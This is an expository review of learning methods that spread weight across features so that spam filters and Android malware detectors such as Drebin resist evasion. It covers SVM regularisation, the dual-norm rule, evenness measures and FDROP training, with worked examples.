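# Learning methods that limit how much any few features can drive a classifier's decision

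## How a few features come to decide a classification

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or malicious and benign apps. It bases its decision on features, which are measured properties of an input, for example whether an email contains a certain word or whether an app requests a certain permission. A learning algorithm usually derives the sorting rule from labelled examples, and that rule often depends mostly on a small number of features. Anyone who can change those few features can change the classification. Spammers and malware authors have good reason to try this, and security researchers call such an attempt evasion.

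Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built learning methods that limit how far any small group of features can move a decision. Some methods train the classifier to withstand the loss of its most useful features. Others cap the weight of each feature, combine classifiers that each use part of the features, or set limits according to how hard each feature is to change. Sec-SVM, an Android malware detector, caps the weights. Most experiments are on spam filters and Android malware, and some are on images.

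### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

A linear classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. For an input x with d features the score is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose a toy spam filter has four yes/no features, each equal to 1 if a certain word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. The weights are 2.0 for "winner", 0.8 for "free", −0.6 for "invoice" and −1.5 for "meeting", and the bias is −1.0. The filter adds the bias to the weights of the words that occur, and a score of zero or above means malicious while a negative score means benign. An email containing "winner" and "free" scores 2.0 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, so the filter marks it as spam. Without "free" it would still score 1.0 and be marked as spam, but without "winner" it would score −0.2 and get through, so the classification of this email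 depends on "winner" alone.

These simple classifiers have stayed in use because they need little memory and processing time and because people can understand their decisions. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) gives the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin as an example.

The weights come from training. The usual algorithm in this literature is the support vector machine (SVM), which picks the weights and bias that minimise

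½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples and yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a benign one. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. A spam email that scores 1.8 costs nothing. One that scores 0.3 costs 0.7, although it falls on the correct side, and one that scores −0.2 costs 1.2. Training therefore pushes examples past the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The first term, known as L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, which keeps the classifier from fitting accidents of the training set. The constant C sets the trade-off: a high C puts more emphasis on fitting the training examples, a low C on keeping the weights small. In practice it may not matter much. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, found that C had little effect on accuracy in Android malware detection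 until it grew large enough to cause overfitting.

### Why training concentrates weight

Nothing in the SVM's objective concerns what happens if a feature changes after training. The form of the solution makes the consequence visible. Each weight works out as

w_j = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ

where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C and exceeds zero only for training examples at the margin or on the wrong side of it. With yes/no features, a weight is thus the total α of the malicious examples that have the feature, minus the total α of the benign examples that have it. A feature that is common in one class and rare in the other collects a large weight. A feature that appears about equally in both ends up near zero.

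Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) give an extreme case in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*. If one feature equalled the correct label, an L2-regularised algorithm would probably put most of its weight on that feature, however informative the others were. By the formula above, L2 regularisation gives equal weight to two features that have the same values in every example, but it does not share weight between an excellent predictor and a merely good one. L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, concentrates weight further and sets many weights to exactly zero. Designers have often wanted this because a short list of non-zero weights is fast to evaluate and easy to explain.

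Relying on a few features does harm only when future inputs differ from the training data, and standard training assumes they won't. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that this assumption fails in security applications because adversaries alter their inputs in response to the classifier. It also fails when data changes in ordinary ways. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found that in a collection of Google Play apps spanning four years, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the later test period never occurred in the training year.

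A strong predictor may also have been spurious from the start. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that the way researchers collect data can introduce artifacts, from which a classifier then learns false associations. The size of a feature's weight does not show whether the feature is an artifact or a real sign of malice.

### Accidental loss and deliberate evasion

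Features can disappear even when no one is attacking the classifier. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) mention camera pixels that fail in a face-recognition system, and topical words such as "hurricane" that indicate spam for a while and then stop appearing in it. Dekel and colleagues describe a medical diagnosis system whose designers give every training patient every test, but later patients have missing results because their insurance covers fewer tests or the equipment failed. A contaminated blood sample can also replace several features with noise at once.

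Unlike these accidents, evasion involves an attacker who chooses which features to change. If a classifier with 10,000 features loses two at random, its heaviest feature will be among them about once in 5,000 cases. An attacker who knows the weights can pick that feature every time, or choose different features for each input. Attackers can also add features, whereas a dead pixel only removes one. Globerson and Roweis, like Dekel and colleagues, prepare for the worst possible choice of lost features, partly because nobody can predict which ones will be lost. A classifier that withstands the worst loss of a given size also withstands every accidental loss of that size.

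### Sparse and dense attacks

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how much an attacker changed. They treat the change as a vector with one entry per feature and measure it with a norm. Four norms recur:

| Norm | What it measures | One feature changed by 1 | Four features changed by 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
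| L2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute value | 1 | 0.25 |

A sparse attack changes few features, each by as much as allowed, while a dense attack changes every feature slightly. Demontis, Russu and their co-authors model sparse attacks with a limit on the L1 norm and dense attacks with a limit on the L2 norm. Judging from the table, this is because a unit of change adds the same amount to the L1 norm whichever feature it is applied to, so the attacker has no reason to change any features except those with the largest weights. Under L2, however, splitting the same total equally across four features halves the norm.

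Whether a sparse or a dense attack is more realistic depends on the data. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible to keep the message readable, while someone altering a photograph may prefer tiny changes to every pixel over a few obvious ones. When Demontis and colleagues tried both attacks on images of handwritten digits, the sparse attacks left salt-and-pepper specks and the dense attacks left a slight blur. Yes/no features can't change by a small amount; they either flip or stay the same. L0 and L1 therefore both count the flips, and the attacks on spam filters and Android malware detectors in this literature are almost all sparse.

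Researchers usually set a maximum distance, let a simulated attacker make the most damaging changes it can within that distance, and measure how the detection rate falls as the maximum increases.

### What attackers know and what they can change

The outcome also depends on how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the trained classifier. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. A gray-box attacker falls in between. In one common case, the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and has similar data, which can be used to train a substitute classifier.

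White-box attackers are probably uncommon in practice, but researchers simulate them because the result bounds the damage that less informed attackers could do with the same changes. Another reason is that, as NIST notes, published defences have repeatedly held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Attackers are also limited to changes that leave their app or file working, and adding content is usually easier than removing it. Adding a permission to an Android app's declarations does not affect what the app already does, whereas deleting one can disable the function that needed it. Attackers can sometimes remove items from the code, but Demontis and colleagues stress that a single mistake may stop the app from running. Biggio and colleagues treat removing content from PDF files as infeasible. They add that inserting content can change several features at once, so even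 additions are somewhat constrained.

An attacker can evade a linear classifier even without removing any features. In the toy filter, suppose the spammer must keep "winner" and "free". Adding "meeting" lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.3, and adding "invoice" as well lowers it to −0.3. The email still contains all the evidence of spam, but the added words cancel it in the sum. Herzog and colleagues attribute this weakness to summation and also find it in simple neural networks, whose first layer adds up contributions from the features present. They note that Lowd and Meek evaded spam filters this way some twenty years ago, using words typical of legitimate mail. In a later study of PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, inserting content lowered the scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

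### Drebin, the recurring test case

Many of the methods in this field have had their main test on Drebin, an Android malware detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, designed to run on the phone itself. Drebin inspects an app without executing it. It reads the manifest, a file in which every app declares its components and needs, and the compiled code. From these it extracts strings in eight groups:

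| Source | Feature group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | GPS, camera |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | permission to send text messages |
| Manifest | App components | the name of a background service |
| Manifest | Filtered intents (system messages the app listens for) | notice that the phone has finished starting up |
| Code | Restricted API calls (system functions that require a permission) | sending a text message |
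| Code | Used permissions | permissions that the code's calls actually need |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | reading the device's identity number |
| Code | Network addresses | a server's hostname |

Every distinct string becomes one yes/no feature, and a linear SVM classifies each app from these features. Arp and colleagues counted roughly 545,000 features. Demontis, Melis and their co-authors used a different extraction tool on nearly the same apps and found more than a million. They kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps, with no significant loss of accuracy. Of those, 3,777 were network addresses and 3,029 were suspicious API calls.

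The learned weights are concentrated in a few features, some of which are redundant. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends expensive text messages, four of the five most influential features concern telephony or messaging, with weights from 0.52 to 1.12. One behaviour leaves several traces, and Dekel and colleagues regard such redundancy as a precondition for tolerating lost features at all. For another family, DroidKungFu, the weights fall from 2.02 for the top feature to 0.49 for the fifth.

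*Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for SecML, a software library for testing the security of machine learning, computes each feature's attribution, meaning its share of a single decision. Out of 1,227,080 features, the top ten account for about 48% of the total attribution for one benign app and 67% for one malicious app. Two apps are little evidence on their own, but the tutorial describes the pattern as typical of such classifiers.

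Drebin is an old Android feature extractor that researchers still use. Herzog and colleagues report that more detectors are built on it than on any other Android feature extractor, which makes it convenient for comparing learning methods on the same features.

### Detection rate at 1% false positives

A detector that flags every app catches all malware, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the number of false alarms. Researchers commonly move the threshold (or, equivalently, adjust the bias) until the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign apps, then measure the share of malware it catches. On 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, Drebin caught 94% of the malware at that setting. Earlier methods that also analysed apps without running them caught between 10% and 50%.

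Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on who runs the detector. The average US smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so about one phone in three would show at least one false alarm. Arp and colleagues considered this rate acceptable. The commercial virus scanners in their comparison had rates of 0.3% or lower. An app store screening hundreds of thousands of apps would wrongly flag thousands at a 1% rate.

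The 94% also comes from splitting the apps at random into training and test sets. This puts old and new apps in both sets, which favours the assumption that the two look alike. Results also depend on how the data was collected. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors, including Drebin, on two respected datasets covering the same years, and all five did consistently better on one than on the other. One difference between the datasets was how many virus scanners had to flag an app before it counted as malware. Detection rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the fall in detection within one study is usually the safer guide.

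In white-box tests by Demontis and colleagues, the plain SVM's detection rate at 1% false positives fell to 60% after only two feature changes per app. The SVM's largest weight averaged about 2.5, but SVM training stops penalising an example once its score is at least 1 past the boundary on the correct side. A malicious app that only just meets that margin can therefore be classified as benign after a single change.

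## Why spreading weight makes evasion by few changes harder

For any linear classifier whose features have a limited range, an input's score and the classifier's largest weight give a lower bound on how many changes an attacker needs.

### The minimum number of changes

Let every feature lie between 0 and 1, as yes/no features do, and suppose an attacker turns an input x into x′ by changing k features. The bias drops out of the difference, so the score falls by

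f(x) − f(x′) = Σ w_j (x_j − x′_j)

where the sum runs over the changed features. No feature can move by more than 1, so each term is at most |w_j|. The attacker can do no better than to change the k features with the largest absolute weights, and none of these exceeds the L-infinity norm ‖w‖∞, the largest absolute weight of all:

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ sum of the k largest |w_j| ≤ k · ‖w‖∞

The input passes as benign only once its score is below zero, so the attacker has to lower the score by more than f(x). Therefore

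k > f(x) / ‖w‖∞

An app that scores 5 withstands any two changes if the largest weight is 2.5, and any ten if the largest weight is 0.5.

An attacker may need more changes than this minimum, because a change lowers the score only if it removes a present feature with a positive weight or adds an absent feature with a negative weight. In a given app, the features with the largest absolute weights may not meet either condition.

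In their Android study, Demontis and colleagues derived the same inequality as a limit on sensitivity, which they define as the fall in the score divided by the L1 norm of the change. With yes/no features, this is the average fall per changed feature, and it cannot exceed the largest absolute weight. To compare classifiers, they scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1, which doesn't change any decisions if the bias is scaled by the same factor. The highest possible sensitivity then ranges from 1/d, when all d weights have the same absolute value, to 1, when a single feature has all the weight. Earlier researchers had recommended evenly spread weights on intuition, but the inequality gave designers a specific quantity to keep small, the largest absolute weight after scaling.

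### A worked example

Take two spam filters with the same ten yes/no features, all of them suspicious. Each filter has a bias of −4 and weights that sum to 10, so an email with all ten features scores 6 on both. The concentrated filter has weights of 5, 2 and 1 and seven weights of 2/7. The even filter has ten weights of 1. The attacker removes the heaviest features first:

| Features removed | Score, concentrated filter | Score, even filter |
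|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 6 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 7 | −3.1 | −1 |

Evading the concentrated filter takes two removals, while evading the even filter takes seven rather than six, because a score of exactly zero still counts as malicious. The formula gives more than 6/5 = 1.2 changes for the first filter and more than 6/1 = 6 for the second. The smallest whole numbers above these bounds are two and seven, which match the counts in this example.

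Knowing the weights also helps an attacker less against the even filter. An attacker who removes two features at random evades the concentrated filter in only one case out of 45, because only the pair with weights 5 and 2 has enough combined weight. An attacker who knows the weights can choose that pair and succeed every time. When all weights are equal, as Demontis and colleagues point out, any set of features of a given size works as well as any other.

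Now suppose the features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the attacker lowers all ten by the same amount e. The concentrated filter's score falls by 5e + 2e + e + 7 · (2/7)e = 10e, and so does the even filter's. Both filters fail once e exceeds 0.6, so spreading the weight doesn't help against this dense attack, even though it forces a sparse attacker to make five more removals.

### Two measures of evenness

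Researchers use two formulas to express how evenly a classifier spreads its weight. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, set them side by side. The older one starts from cumulative shares. Let F_k be the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k heaviest features. Then

E₁ = 2/(d − 1) · [d − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d)]

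For the concentrated filter, the shares start at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, then rise in equal steps to 1. They add up to 8.4, so E₁ = (2/9) · (10 − 8.4) ≈ 0.36. For the even filter, the shares rise from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They add up to 5.5, so E₁ = 1. A filter with all its weight on one feature would have E₁ = 0.

The newer measure compares the L1 norm with the largest weight:

E₂ = ‖w‖₁ / (d · ‖w‖∞)

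It comes to 10/(10 · 5) = 0.2 for the concentrated filter and 10/(10 · 1) = 1 for the even one. Its lowest possible value is 1/d rather than 0. This measure fits directly into the minimum number of changes, since

f(x) / ‖w‖∞ = (f(x) / ‖w‖₁) · d · E₂

In the example, the score is 0.6 of the total weight for both filters, so the formula gives 0.6 · 10 · 0.2 = 1.2 for one and 0.6 · 10 · 1 = 6 for the other.

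The largest weight is the only individual weight that E₂ depends on, so E₂ can be the same for filters whose other weights differ. For example, a filter with five weights of 2 and five of zero has an E₂ of 0.5, and so does a filter with one weight of 2 and nine of 8/9. With the same bias and email as before, evading the first filter takes four removals and evading the second takes six. Their E₁ values differ, at 0.44 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

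Both measures also depend on how many features one counts. Adding ten features of zero weight to the even filter cuts E₂ from 1 to 0.5, although the attacker still has to remove seven features. This matters for Drebin, where most of the roughly one million features are absent from any one app. For this reason, Melis and colleagues, who apply the measures to attributions instead of weights, count only 1,000 features per app.

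A more direct measure is the minimum number of changes an attacker needs, averaged over many malicious inputs. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) uses this average, called "hardness of evasion". Computing it requires simulating an attack on every input, whereas computing evenness requires only the weights.

The shortcut can be misleading. In tests on malicious PDF files by Demontis and colleagues, one classifier had a lower E₂ than the standard SVM but withstood evasion better. The simulated attacker could only add content, while E₂ also counts weights that matter only when an attacker removes content. Against additions alone, the relevant quantity is the largest negative weight among the features that the file lacks. The two filters in the worked example have no negative weights, so an attacker limited to additions could not lower their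 scores.

### Regularisation as preparation for the worst case

So far the argument compares classifiers after training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, connect it to training itself. They imagine an adversary who may shift the training examples before the algorithm fits its weights, and who chooses the shifts that hurt most. The adversary has one budget c for the whole training set: the sizes of all the shifts together may not exceed c. The learner looks for the weights that do best under the worst such shifts. Xu and colleagues proved that this problem has the same solution as an ordinary one without an adversary, namely to minimise

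c · ‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

This is the SVM objective with a norm of the weights as the penalty. The appropriate norm depends on how one measures the adversary's shifts.

The proof starts from the fact that shifting an example changes its score by the dot product of the weights and the shift. By definition, a shift of size 1 can change the score by at most the dual of the norm that measures the shift, applied to the weights. The total loss can therefore rise by at most c times that dual norm. To show that the adversary can reach this maximum, Xu and colleagues assume that no linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly. Then at least one example always lies on the wrong side, where any further push raises the loss by the full change in score, and the adversary can use the entire budget on that example. If the classes are separable, the adversary may have to use part of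 the budget to get an example past its safety margin, which does not raise the loss. The penalised objective is then only an upper limit on the worst case. Datasets with more features than examples, such as Drebin's, may well be separable.

The standard SVM penalises the L2 norm, which is its own dual. (It uses the squared norm, but this only changes the value of c that gives the same solution.) Its training therefore already accounts for a worst case, but one in which the adversary's changes are limited in Euclidean length and the best attack shifts every feature that has any weight. Spammers and malware authors instead change a few features completely.

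The shared budget limits what the theorem guarantees. Xu and colleagues chose it because letting the adversary shift each of m examples by up to c could require a penalty m times as large, which they considered far too pessimistic for ordinary noise. But if the shifts are measured in the L1 norm and c = 1, the adversary can flip only one yes/no feature in one example out of the whole training set, while a real evader can change several features in every malicious app. The theorem therefore helps in choosing the kind of penalty, but not in working out how many changes the trained classifier will withstand, which depends on each input's score and the largest weight.

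To choose the norm when nobody knows what the changes will look like, Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and examining how much and in which directions they differ. This would work for ordinary drift in the data, but it could hardly reveal what an attacker will do if the training set contains no evasion attempts.

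### Matching the penalty to the attack

The rule that follows from the theorem is to penalise the dual of the norm that limits the attacker:

| What limits the attacker | Largest fall in score for a change of size e | Penalty to use | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm (sparse attack) | e · ‖w‖∞ | L-infinity | many equal absolute values |
| L2 norm (dense attack) | e · ‖w‖₂ | L2 | uneven, few exact zeros |
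| L-infinity norm (dense attack) | e · ‖w‖₁ | L1 | many exact zeros |

An attacker with an L1 budget uses all of it on the feature with the largest absolute weight. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can change every feature by the full amount, so the attack's effect on the score depends on the sum of the absolute weights. The filters in the worked example had the same L1 norm, so the same dense attack evaded them.

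Demontis and colleagues tested the rule by training SVMs that differed only in their penalty. They used 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails with 200 word features, and about 11,500 PDF files with 114 features that count keywords. They averaged five runs, each with 500 training samples and 500 test samples. Under white-box sparse attacks, the SVM with the L-infinity penalty lost accuracy most slowly on both datasets. They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 until classifiers misclassified it as an 8. On this image, the L-infinity penalty held up better against the sparse attack, and the standard L2 penalty held up better against the dense one. This agrees with the rule, but a single image can only illustrate it, not test it.

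Demontis and colleagues also proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty, for designers who want a short list of non-zero weights, which an L-infinity penalty rarely produces:

(1 − ρ) · ‖w‖₁ + ρ · ‖w‖∞

Raising ρ towards 1 favours equal weights, and lowering it towards 0 favours zero weights. In tests, the compromise between the two gave reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights. On PDF files, this classifier was more secure than the evenness of its weights suggested.

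### The case for sparse weights

Much of the literature on robust classification recommends concentrating weight on a few features rather than spreading it. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a review, reports that L1-regularised regression also solves a worst-case problem and attributes its sparse solutions to robustness. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a theorem for linear classifiers that links sparse weights to robustness against L-infinity attacks.

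*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows why with a simple model in which each feature's average in one class is the negative of its average in the other. The best linear classifier against L-infinity attacks of size ε weights each feature by its average after moving it towards zero by ε, and gives no weight to features whose averages are within ε of zero. With averages of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The attacker can shift the third feature by 0.2, which is more than its average of 0.1 and enough to make a typical malicious value look benign, so giving that feature weight would help the attacker more than the classifier.

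*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) provided new experimental support. The experiments compressed images into 100 to 200 numbers, each a weighted sum of pixels, before passing them to a small neural network. The full version used all pixels in each sum, while the sparse version used only some of them, about 5% for handwritten digits. Both were about equally accurate on unaltered images. When a one-step attack changed the pixels of handwritten digits by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell below 80% with the full sums but stayed above 95% with the sparse ones. At 0.2, the sparse version still got about 70% right, while the full version was close to guessing. Sparse sums also did better at telling photographs of airplanes from photographs of frogs. Their advantage was smaller under an attack that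 could only query the classifier.

Their theory parallels the calculation of the minimum number of changes. For a linear classifier, an L-infinity change can't alter the decision if it is smaller than the score's distance from zero divided by the L1 norm of the weights. Sparse sums tend to have a smaller L1 norm for the same Euclidean length. A sum of length 1 has an L1 norm of 28 if it spreads its weight equally over all 784 pixels of a digit, and about 6 if it uses only 39. Concentrating the weight brought no advantage in the worked example because the L1 norm was held fixed. Steunou and colleagues stress that sparsity helps only if the scores stay about as far from zero as before, as they did in these experiments. All their attacks had an L-infinity or L2 limit, so the results don't show how well sparse sums would resist an attacker who changes a few pixels completely.

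Adversarial training can produce the same preference for sparsity, even if the developer doesn't intend it. This method, often used for image classifiers, trains on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered, usually within an L-infinity limit. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) analyses a close relative of this procedure in networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the attack size shrinks at a suitable rate, training settles on one of the most accurate classifiers, chosen partly for the small L1 norm of its gradient. The gradient lists how strongly a small change in each feature moves the output, and in a linear classifier it is the list of weights. In the paper's experiments, gradients were also sparser after adversarial training. By the dual-norm rule, a developer who trained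 a malware detector this way would be defending against the wrong attack, small changes to many features rather than large changes to a few.

### Can one classifier have both kinds of protection?

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both large changes to a few features and small changes to many. Their data model has one strong feature, which equals the class label (+1 or −1) with a fixed probability, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 whose average is slightly above zero in one class and slightly below zero in the other.

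Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with averages of ±0.02. Their sum then averages ±200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can move this sum by only 2, but shifting every weak feature by 0.04 moves it by 400 and swaps the two classes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by that shift, but fails when the attacker uses the L1 budget of 2 to turn +1 into −1. Tramèr and Boneh showed that every classifier in this model, linear or not, has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

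The proof covers a simplified model and particular attack sizes, and the paper also describes settings in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks. On real images the conflict was milder but still present. Networks trained against several kinds of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against one kind. The worst case was handwritten digits with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, where the network classified only about half of the attacked images correctly.

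The conflict mostly disappears for yes/no features such as spam words and app permissions. An L-infinity limit below 1 permits no change to these features, and a limit of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the entire input. The sensible limit for such data is therefore on the number of changes, and under that limit the rule favours even weights. Designers of image classifiers still have to decide which attack worries them more.

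### Where the argument needs care

Protection depends on the score relative to the largest weight, not on small weights alone. Dividing all weights and the bias by ten makes the largest weight ten times smaller, but it also shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves every decision unchanged. SVM training limits this rescaling because the hinge loss penalizes examples that score below 1 on the correct side, so a classifier with smaller weights needs more features to reach that score.

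Perfectly even weights don't guarantee that evasion will take many changes either. If the even filter kept its weights but had a bias of −9 instead of −4, the email would score 1 and two removals would be enough to evade detection, which is no better than the concentrated filter. An operator who raises the detection threshold to reduce false alarms likewise brings every malicious input closer to evading detection.

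Spreading weight can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a classifier has ten independent noisy measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first averages +2 in malicious inputs and −2 in benign ones, and the other nine average only +0.1 and −0.1. The most accurate weights are proportional to these averages and misclassify about 2% of inputs. Ten equal weights misclassify about 18%, because the nine weak measurements add far more noise than information. The loss is much smaller when many features are almost equally informative. Drebin's data has some of this redundancy, and Sec-SVM, which caps the weights without forcing them to be equal, has only a slightly lower detection rate there.

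Discarding the weak features instead is risky. Zhang and colleagues note that a spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email but much easier to evade, because the attacker has fewer words to deal with. A designer who judges features by accuracy alone would not notice the difference.

The minimum also depends on features having a limited range. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, consider an attacker who may set k features to any value. A single change then defeats every linear classifier, however small its weights, because a large enough value outweighs everything else. This can happen in practice when features are counts, since an attacker can insert the same PDF keyword thousands of times. Demontis and colleagues had to limit each keyword in their simulated attacks to the highest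 count in the training data. A detector can also cap the counts itself.

Delgosha and colleagues propose a different remedy, the truncated sum. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, but discards the k largest and k smallest products before adding the rest, so extreme values drop out. If the attacker changes at most k features, the truncated sum differs from the unaltered input's full sum by at most 8k times that input's largest single product. This nonlinear method, too, therefore works best when no feature contributes much more than the others. Their classifier can also ignore some features, and according to their error formula, the ones worth ignoring can be the most informative. In their model, where features follow bell curves and are independent within each class, the combined method approaches the lowest possible error as the number of features grows. *Generalization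 Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a later design that uses truncated sums in the first layer of a neural network.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker must change each feature separately and that all features are equally hard to change. Some features are much harder to change than others, and editing a real file often changes several at once. In the worked example, if all ten suspicious features were traces of one text-messaging function, deleting that function would remove them all, and the even filter would fail after one edit. This is a practical concern because the SVM tends to give equal weight to features that always occur together, so those weights look even although the attacker has only one thing to change.

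## Training against the worst-case loss of features

The penalties discussed so far depend only on the weights. They don't account for which features occur together in a given email or app, or how its score would change if some were removed. Globerson and Roweis's method, FDROP, trains a linear classifier on examples from which a simulated adversary has deleted the most useful features.

Deleting a feature means setting it to zero, as when a word no longer occurs in an email. The adversary may delete up to K features from each training example, but not the bias. It can choose a different set for every example, and it knows the current weights.

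### What the adversary deletes

In an example with label y (+1 or −1), feature j contributes c_j = y · w_j · x_j to the margin, which is the score multiplied by the label. The worst deletion removes the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those K contributions, the hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y f(x) + s)

FDROP minimises the total of these worst-case losses, multiplied by C, plus the usual L2 penalty.

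In the toy spam filter, an adversary with K = 1 deletes "winner" from the email containing "winner" and "free", raising the email's hinge loss from 0 to 1.2. Training can reduce this loss by moving weight from "winner" to other words.

The adversary also removes words from legitimate emails. An email that contains "winner", "invoice" and "meeting" scores −1.1 and has no ordinary loss, but removing "meeting" raises its score to 0.4 and its loss to 1.4. FDROP therefore discourages reliance on single benign words too. This may help against spammers who add such words, since each added word lowers the score by less, but the adversary in FDROP never adds words.

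### Turning the game into one quadratic program

With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion ways to delete ten features from an example. For fixed weights, sorting the features by their contributions finds the worst deletion immediately. But the weights change during training, and the worst deletion changes with them. Globerson and Roweis handled this with linear-programming duality.

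Let r_j be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 if not. For one example, the adversary's problem is to

maximise Σ r_j c_j, where Σ r_j = K and 0 ≤ r_j ≤ 1

Allowing fractional values of r_j changes nothing, because a linear objective with these constraints always has a best solution in whole numbers. The trouble is that the learner wants to minimise over the weights while the adversary maximises over r, and each c_j contains a weight, so the two sets of unknowns multiply each other. Duality replaces the maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value:

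minimise K z + Σ v_j, where z + v_j ≥ c_j and v_j ≥ 0

The variable z acts as a threshold, and v_j is the amount by which the jth contribution exceeds it. With contributions of 5, 2 and 1 and K = 2, a threshold of 2 gives the minimum, 2 · 2 + 3 = 7, which is the sum of the two largest contributions.

Both players' problems are now minimisations, so they can be merged into one:

minimise ½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ

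where, for every example i and feature j,

ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ w_j xᵢⱼ
ξᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

This is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver can find the best weights without getting stuck in a merely local optimum.

The solution resembles the SVM's. Each weight is

w_j = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ (1 − λᵢⱼ)

which is the SVM formula with an extra factor. The λ values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K for each example. They are positive only for the features that the adversary would delete, so a dominant feature gets less weight, or none, from the examples that it dominates.

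### Why the program gets so large

The program needs a separate variable vᵢⱼ for each pair of example and feature. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, that makes a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of roughly this size feasible. For typical general-purpose solvers, memory grows with the square of the number of variables and running time with its cube.

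Globerson and Roweis, now with Teo and Smola, removed this obstacle in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). Their algorithm optimizes the weights directly. In each round, it deletes from every example the K features whose removal most increases the loss under the current weights, then computes the total loss and its slope. These define a linear lower bound on the loss. A small quadratic program with one constraint per round combines all the bounds so far and produces the next weights. The computation per round grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of features, and a few hundred rounds were enough.

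An adversary that must delete the same K features from every example is weaker but harder to train against. Sorting no longer finds the worst set, and the only known exact method was to try every set. This was impractical for Globerson and Roweis, who often needed K to be about 10 or more.

### How FDROP did in tests

The first test used artificial data with 20 features. The rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others −2, so an ordinary learner would rely heavily on the first. Globerson and Roweis trained an SVM and FDROP with K = 1 on intact data, then deleted the first feature from test examples with a probability they varied from 0 to 1. The SVM's error rate rose with that probability, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. These conditions suited FDROP well, since the test deleted a single important feature and K was 1.

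They then used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, choosing the 12 pairs of digits that were hardest for an SVM to tell apart. They trained on only 50 images per digit, deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from each of 300 test images, and repeated the experiment with 20 random samples. FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted.

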